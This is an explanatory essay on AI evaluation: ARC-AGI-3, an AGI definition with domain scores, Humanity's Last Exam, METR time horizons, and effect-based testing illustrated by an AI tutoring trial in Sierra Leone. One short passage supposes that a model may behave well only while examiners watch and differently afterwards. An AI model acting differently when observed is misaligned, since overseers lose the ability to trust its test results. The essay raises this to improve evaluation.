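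ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything. Later levels count for more than early ones. When the benchmark came out, the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

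The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games because it kept only those in which at least two of the ten members of the public who tried them finished every level. An average person would therefore not score 100%. Even someone who finished every level would score 25% if they consistently took twice as many actions as the human baseline. People were still far ahead of the machines in March 2026, but the 100% and 0.5% figures measure different things.

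The gap closed in less than six months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one set-up and 62.7% in another. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves.

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the software around the model, called a "harness". The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses conversations that get too long for it. OpenAI found the same effect with an older model in July (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%.

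Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could keep its reasoning and 70.3% in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 81.2%. The standard harness helps compare companies' models under equal conditions. But a person playing the game can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and letting a model keep its reasoning gives it a similar advantage without telling it anything about the game. The 100% score therefore seems a fair measure of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

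A harness designed for particular games is different, because much of the intelligence behind the model's score can come from the designers, as it did with one that researchers at Duke University built after seeing three of the games. On a variant of a game with which it worked well, that harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

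Machines still cost more than people. GPT-6 Astra played a test set of 55 games, and its near-perfect run cost about $340 a game, while its weaker run in the standard harness cost about $475. The foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, or about $20 a game. Chollet's definition concerns efficiency, and by price the near-perfect run was about 17 times less efficient than the human players. The official score counts only actions in the game, not the computing power the model uses between moves.

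A website could have used these games to tell people from machines in March 2026, but not by September. By then the best model played better than most people, so it would have had to waste moves to seem human.

ARC's designers instead want to measure what people can still learn more efficiently than AI can, and they expect to need a new version whenever machines catch up. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A large gap between human and AI scores at release is therefore partly a result of how they choose the puzzles, and how quickly the gap closes is more informative. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4, which will require solvers to invent new ideas, in early 2027.

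### Ten kinds of human ability

ARC focuses on one kind of ability, but a person could be good at puzzles and still be unable to remember what happened yesterday. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus, the critic who called language models flawed imitators, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

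Hendrycks and colleagues base their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tasks on which the same people tended to do well. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a list of 16 and turned the rest into ten domains. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

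| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
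| Storing long-term memories | Summarise a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's profile is very uneven. It got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, which nearly every adult can do, so it differs from people more than you would guess from its total of 57. This unevenness also helps to explain how GPT-5, with a persona prompt, could win 59% of its games in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute Turing test, since no judge came back the next day to check whether it remembered the conversation.

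Several critics object to adding up the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% for speed and zero for long-term memory would get nine points from those two domains, although it is doubtful that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. He also objects to testing a system only once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and tries averages that penalise low scores more heavily. The harshest of the familiar averages is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to zero because one of its scores is zero.

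A deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, and a rule that therefore gives them no general intelligence must be wrong. Even under the original rule, that person couldn't reach 100, so a score below 100 doesn't prove that someone lacks general intelligence. The ten separate scores are more useful than any single total.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that borrowing an established theory doesn't make the whole score objective. The theory supplies the abilities to test, but the researchers still decided how to adapt each test to machines, how to weight it and how to combine the results.

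In 2007, Legg and Hutter had already objected to giving machines human intelligence tests, which assume that the test-taker is not just a collection of tricks for answering test questions. A person who can repeat a long list of digits usually has a good memory for other things too, but a developer can build a machine that only repeats digits. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining abilities instead of publishing a fixed set of questions. Examiners can keep inventing new tasks, though their results will then be harder to compare.

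GPT-5 now has several successors, so its score of 57 is weak evidence about the best current models. But in October 2025, when a machine could already keep up with people in conversation, GPT-5 was still more than 40 points below the human level.

### An exam nobody could pass

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it by collecting very hard questions from specialists and discarding those that leading models could already answer. One sample question asks for a translation of an ancient Palmyrene inscription, and another asks how many tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

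*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set of questions. Scores were low partly because Phan and colleagues had removed the questions that models got right. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because tools may help a model look things up.

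The exam ranks AI models well, but people in general never beat machines on it. A specialist might answer the questions in one field, but almost nobody could do well in every field. If a witness in a Turing test got 74% of these questions right, the judge would know at once that it was the machine.

An exam becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum, because the questions that models still miss may be badly worded or have wrong answers in the key. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect expert would score about 90%, and a model that scored higher would probably have learned the mistakes.

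### Measuring AI in hours of human work

A percentage score has no natural meaning outside its exam. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, uses a scale that does, based on how long tasks take people. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's "time horizon". AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, reports a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

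The horizon is the time a task takes a person. The model may finish much faster, and may fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that they now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

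Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated this rate from METR's earlier data and compared it with about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) accounted for a sizable share of computing spending.

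Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes many people's reading of METR's graph as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers. Two features of the measure support this criticism. A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. If a project consisted of four separate tasks at the edge of a model's horizon, the model would complete all four only about 6% of the time unless someone caught its mistakes. The tasks also come mainly from software, where developers can train a model on millions of programs that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check, such as advising a grieving client.

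The time horizon ranks machines by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. A person doesn't have a time horizon in the same sense, so the measure gives no human score for a model to reach and can't show when a gap between people and machines has closed.

### The cost of a longer ruler

Researchers call a benchmark "saturated" when a model passes nearly every task in it, because the model's score then has little room to rise. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. Those are expensive because somebody has to do each task to find out how long it takes.

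*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a 27-hour horizon would reach 32 hours in less than a month and about 270 hours in a year. Having two people do each of 50 tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work, and cost more than $8 million at the same hourly rate.

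Saturation matters most when we want to know what a machine can't do. If a model fails every long task, it probably can't yet carry out a complicated project alone, such as an attack on a computer network. We can't rule that out for a model that passes every task, because the score doesn't show how much harder a task it could have managed.

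## Judging AI by its effects instead of its likeness to humans

Most of the tests and scores proposed so far compare machines with people, whether through conversation, puzzles or the time a professional needs for a task. Some researchers think this comparison is a mistake that even a better successor to the Turing Test would repeat. They would instead check whether a system suits its job and whether people are better off for using it. For example, an AI tutor doesn't have to resemble a teacher to help a child with fractions, and it might teach badly even if it imitated one perfectly.

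### Three standpoints

José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues argued in "The next Turing tests" (*Science*, August 2026) that AI should be judged by its effects instead of its likeness to humans. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge's Center for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), they accept that researchers largely gave up the Turing Test as a formal benchmark years ago, but they think its focus on humanlike intelligence still influences how people talk about AGI and superintelligence. They propose judging AI from three standpoints, which they call diversity, partnership and systemicity.

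Diversity concerns the fit between a system and a role. Evaluators would measure the system's strengths, weaknesses and behaviour separately, then compare this profile with what the role requires. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories would matter a lot for a tutor that has to follow a child's progress all year, but hardly at all for a program that translates one letter. This approach does not rank systems on a single scale that runs from human to "superhuman".

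Partnership concerns how AI affects the people who work with it. It may support their thinking and creativity, or it may leave them dependent and out of practice. To find out which, evaluators would have to measure what people can do with the system and, after months or years, what they can still do without it. For example, a driver can find any address with a navigation app, but may get lost without it after relying on it for ten years.

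Systemicity covers the effects on society as a whole, including people who never use the system. An AI that writes job applications may help the first applicant who uses it, but once every applicant uses it, employers just receive thousands of equally polished letters. Studying individual users would not reveal this.

### A maths tutor in Sierra Leone

A randomised trial of an AI tutor, run before the *Science* article appeared, gives an idea of what these standpoints would require in practice. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini tuned to build understanding instead of giving answers.

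Teachers in those classes used Gemini for two of their four weekly maths lessons over eight weeks. They introduced the topic, put pupils in pairs with a shared tablet or computer, and then led a class discussion. The other classes continued with their usual lessons. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

The tutor classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

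*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, equates the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The conversion implies that pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year, which helps explain why the figure is so large. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the extra progress would be less than a fifth of a year.

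How well Gemini suits tutoring depends on what it does when a pupil is stuck, which a maths exam wouldn't show. A model that immediately solved every problem would get full marks but might teach very little. In the trial, Gemini asked a guiding question in 76.4% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2.1%. Another Gemini model classified the messages, which is a reason for some caution. Because pupils shared devices, the researchers couldn't link conversations to test scores, so the trial doesn't show whether the guiding questions were what helped.

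The pupils took the final test without AI, as *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) notes in a review of such trials. This is the most important detail for judging partnership, because it means the gain was in what the pupils themselves could do. The same review describes an experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto. Those with access to ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions and did no better on an unassisted exam than those without it. This shows that an AI can be proficient in a subject without helping students get better at it.

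Google also reports that pupils' habits improved. Pupils simply sought a solution in 25% of their questions in the first week and 10% in the last. But Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the final three weeks, so some of the change may be due to the new model.

No one knows whether the pupils will remember what they learned or come to rely on the tutor. Data collection ended on 10 December 2025, five days after the last lessons, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where the researchers registered the trial in advance.

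The comparison also can't isolate Gemini's effect, because the tutor classes had new devices, pair work and specially prepared lessons as well. Google and Fab AI say that the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's and that the intervention was not a technological fix. A third group, doing the same pair work with printed exercises, would have shown how much the AI added.

The results are most worrying for systemicity. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation a pupil started above average. If an average pupil gained 0.258, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 and a pupil one below gained about 0.06. If the same trend continues, pupils who started more than 1.3 standard deviations below average would have gained nothing or lost ground. About 9% of pupils would be that far behind if scores follow a bell curve. The estimate is shaky at that extreme,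 but the tutor clearly did more for pupils who were already ahead and needed it less.

The researchers say this is common with educational technology, and they suspect the main barriers are motivation, reading and experience with computers. A text-based tutor may be the wrong tool for a child who reads poorly, which again depends on the tutor's profile.

A minister considering a national programme would have to think about more than test scores. The trial stationed a monitor at every school to charge the devices and fix technical problems. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, particularly in rural areas, and money spent on tablets and monitors can't be used to pay teachers. Teachers in the trial scheduled the sessions, and 69% of pupils reached the target of 12 hours. Google contrasts this with the roughly 5% who typically take up educational technology voluntarily, but these pupils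 didn't volunteer, and schools with less support might see much less use.

### Five kinds of measurement

The *Science* article shares its main title with a conference at King's College, Cambridge, where Turing had been a student and a fellow. The page for King’s E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests* (2025) lists six of the article's seven authors among the organisers and speakers. The conference took place on 15 and 16 October 2025, to mark 75 years since Turing's paper. Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, in *From Imitation to Insight*, drew five "pillars" of measurement from the discussions:

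- Process signatures are clues to how a system reaches its answers, such as its response times and the pattern of its mistakes. They might show whether it reasoned, recalled or guessed.
- Learning under constraints means exploring an unfamiliar environment with limited resources, as a curious child does. Evaluators would score how well the system works out what it doesn't know.
- Causal model-building is the ability to work out why things happen and what would change if someone intervened, instead of only predicting what usually comes next.
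- Social value and safety covers results outside the laboratory, including users' well-being and independence, dangerous incidents, and who gains or loses. Independent overseers would check the results.
- Energy accountability means reporting the energy each capability requires. Unlike Winchell's game, it doesn't ask a judge to guess anything from the figure.

No system would pass or fail the whole set. The psychologist Tom Griffiths told the conference that models have "jagged" abilities, partly because they do better when the right answer is common text. An examiner could expose this by giving a model two equally hard puzzles, one with a common sentence as its answer and one with an unusual sentence. A customer could then see where the model was likely to fail.

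Only two of the five pillars concern effects on the world. The others concern how a machine learns and reasons, and they still compare machines with people. Villegas Moreno and colleagues want evaluators to publish normal human ranges for the process measures, and they use a child as their model for learning. Griffiths suggested that people's characteristic limitations may now distinguish them from machines better than their strengths do. This is useful for detecting bots, but it still judges machines by their likeness to humans.

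The speakers had different reasons for distrusting tests that compare AI with humans. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik said that there is no general intelligence, only trade-offs, such as the one between pursuing a known goal and exploring. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, argued that companies make AI humanlike for commercial rather than scientific reasons. In *Imitation and Intelligence*, Forward gives the example of ChatGPT, where adding a chat window to a language model turned it into a global consumer product. If Shevlin is right, a test that rewards humanlikeness encourages something companies already have commercial reasons to pursue.

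### Choosing what to test for

Elizabeth Gibney's report on the Turing Test in *Nature* that October covered a similar argument. Wolsky, in *AI language models killed the Turing test*, summarises its message as a shift from asking whether AI can mimic people to asking what it can do safely and usefully. Briefly's *AI language models killed the Turing test* quotes a suggestion from the report to work out "the kind of AI we want" and test for that. It also quotes a remark that the march towards AGI limits our imagination, including about the kinds of system we don't want.

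The philosopher Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, goes further and wants to abandon the idea of general intelligence. According to Ball's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, she dismissed AGI as meaningless at the Royal Society's anniversary meeting. In a post quoted in 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), she compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from things as they burned. Chemists found that burning involves oxygen and stopped using the word, rather than finding a better way to measure phlogiston. Vallor thinks a richer scientific vocabulary can likewise explain anything that "general intelligence" used to explain.

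Her comparison works better for machines than for people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that pattern needs some explanation. But GPT-5's scores were so uneven that one good result is a poor guide to its other abilities.

The 4 gravitons post gives a different answer in its title, that AGI is an economic term. Even if the term explains nothing about minds, it can matter in business, as it does in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that talk of AGI has kept researchers in controversy instead of helping them agree on goals, which is a more practical complaint than Vallor's.

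The blog Sciencibility (2025) argues that replacing intelligence tests with safety tests brings back the imitation game "in ethical disguise", because a system passes by conforming, not by understanding. This is a real danger if examiners only watch how a model behaves during a test, since it might behave differently afterwards, but it is less of a danger if they measure results. For example, they could judge a tutor by how well its pupils do in an exam they sit without its help, which is harder to fake than patience.

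### What the new measures would miss

Evaluators can measure a system's effects on society only after people have started using it, which is too late for some abilities. An excellent AI tutor might also be able to break into a hospital's computers. Studying its use in classrooms wouldn't reveal that ability, and evaluators need to find it before someone uses it. Workers and governments also need to know in advance which jobs a system could take over, and testing its fit for one role doesn't show this. Exams and measures such as METR's time horizon are therefore still necessary, including those that compare AI with people.

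A collection of measurements also doesn't produce a ranking. Suppose a school must choose between a tutor with the pattern of results in Sierra Leone and an imaginary rival that helps all pupils equally. The gains are in standard deviations:

| Tutor | Weaker pupil | Stronger pupil | Average | Average if the weaker pupil counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the Sierra Leone tutor | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
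| Equal gains | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The better choice depends on how much more the school cares about helping pupils who are behind, and no experiment can determine that. Supporters of the new approach can rightly answer that a single score hides value judgements in its weights, and that the Turing Test also makes one by assuming that seeming human is an achievement. But being open about values doesn't settle who chooses them. A ministry, a parent and the company selling the tutor may all want different things, and the company often pays for the research. Google supplied the tutor in Sierra Leone and led the research. It hired outsiders to set the exam, but according to the registry, the data are not public.

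Time is a harder problem. A company may replace its model several times before a three-year study ends, and Google replaced its model during a nine-week trial. The researchers chose a short trial, arguing that schools need evidence now and that pupils would normally use whatever version was current. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes even shorter trials, lasting four weeks, in English schools. Software randomly assigned each pupil to an AI tutor for science revision or to a control group, then produced the class results automatically. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) shows that trials can also include many institutions.

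Short trials detect quick effects well, but overreliance and lost skills may take years to appear. Short and long studies of companion chatbots, for example, suggested opposite effects. Benefits can also be slow to appear. At the Cambridge conference, the economist Diane Coyle said that many individuals had adopted AI at work but that gains for organisations and the wider economy were lagging.

Asking users how they feel is not a reliable way to measure how AI affects them. Beth Goldberg of Google's Jigsaw unit told the conference that people's trust in AI depends less on its accuracy than on whether they expect it to increase what they can do in future. Someone could therefore feel more capable while becoming less so. The best compromise may be to run short trials and test the same people again a year later, though many of the control group may have started using AI by then.

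### Does it matter whether the machine thinks?

A school can choose a good AI tutor without deciding whether the tutor thinks. Some people will still want to know, and the three standpoints don't answer that question. Johnson describes a commentary in *Nature* in which four academics at the University of California San Diego argue that human-level AI has already arrived. Vallor would say they are asking about something that doesn't exist, and maths scores from Sierra Leone won't settle the disagreement.

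SelfAwarePatterns' *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025) defends a broader version of Turing's idea. It calls a five-minute chat a very weak test, but argues that any judgement about whether something thinks has to start from what it can do. On this view, people who want to examine a machine's internals know which structures to look for only because they have already found them in creatures that behave intelligently. An octopus has a nervous system radically unlike ours, yet many of us consider it intelligent because of its behaviour.

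That is a good reason not to require a humanlike brain, but it doesn't make behaviour sufficient evidence of thought. Once researchers have linked a structure to thought in many animals, they can check for it when behaviour might be misleading, much as doctors look for brain activity in patients who can't respond.

The Cambridge participants agreed that tests can change people's beliefs about machine consciousness but can't settle whether a machine is conscious. Vallor is more certain, writing in Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that "an AI tool is dark inside". If she were wrong and a machine could suffer, a review that counted only the effects on people would leave out the effects on the machine.

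### A test that anyone can follow

Turing's game takes a minute to explain, and anyone can play the judge, which is why Winchell kept its form. Process signatures and confidence intervals are much harder to debate in public, and most people will have to rely on experts to interpret the results.

A simple test also gives people a date to remember. Gonçalves says that the Turing Test served as an early warning because it let people imagine machines that could talk like us long before they existed. But a warning works only if people notice when it comes true, and according to Scientific American, GPT-4.5's pass in 2025 barely made the news. After decades of weak claims such as Eugene Goostman's, people had probably learned to ignore such announcements, so the public may lose less than it seems by giving up the test.

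With dozens of measures available, companies can advertise the ones on which their products do well. Andrew Ng's work-based test is partly an attempt to prevent this. He wrote in The Batch that a company whose machine passed would have created more than "a marketing release". Readers can miss a lot even when the research is careful, as in the Sierra Leone trial. Google DeepMind announced the gain in years of progress and acknowledged that stronger pupils benefited most, but it left out the confidence interval, which shows that the gain might have been tiny.

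The effects of AI can still be easy to understand, just as people understand road deaths without knowing how brakes work. For AI tutors, schools could publish how much the weakest quarter of pupils can do without the tutor a year after they started using it. A parent could understand that figure as easily as the result of an imitation game, although it wouldn't measure the effects of AI in hospitals or offices.
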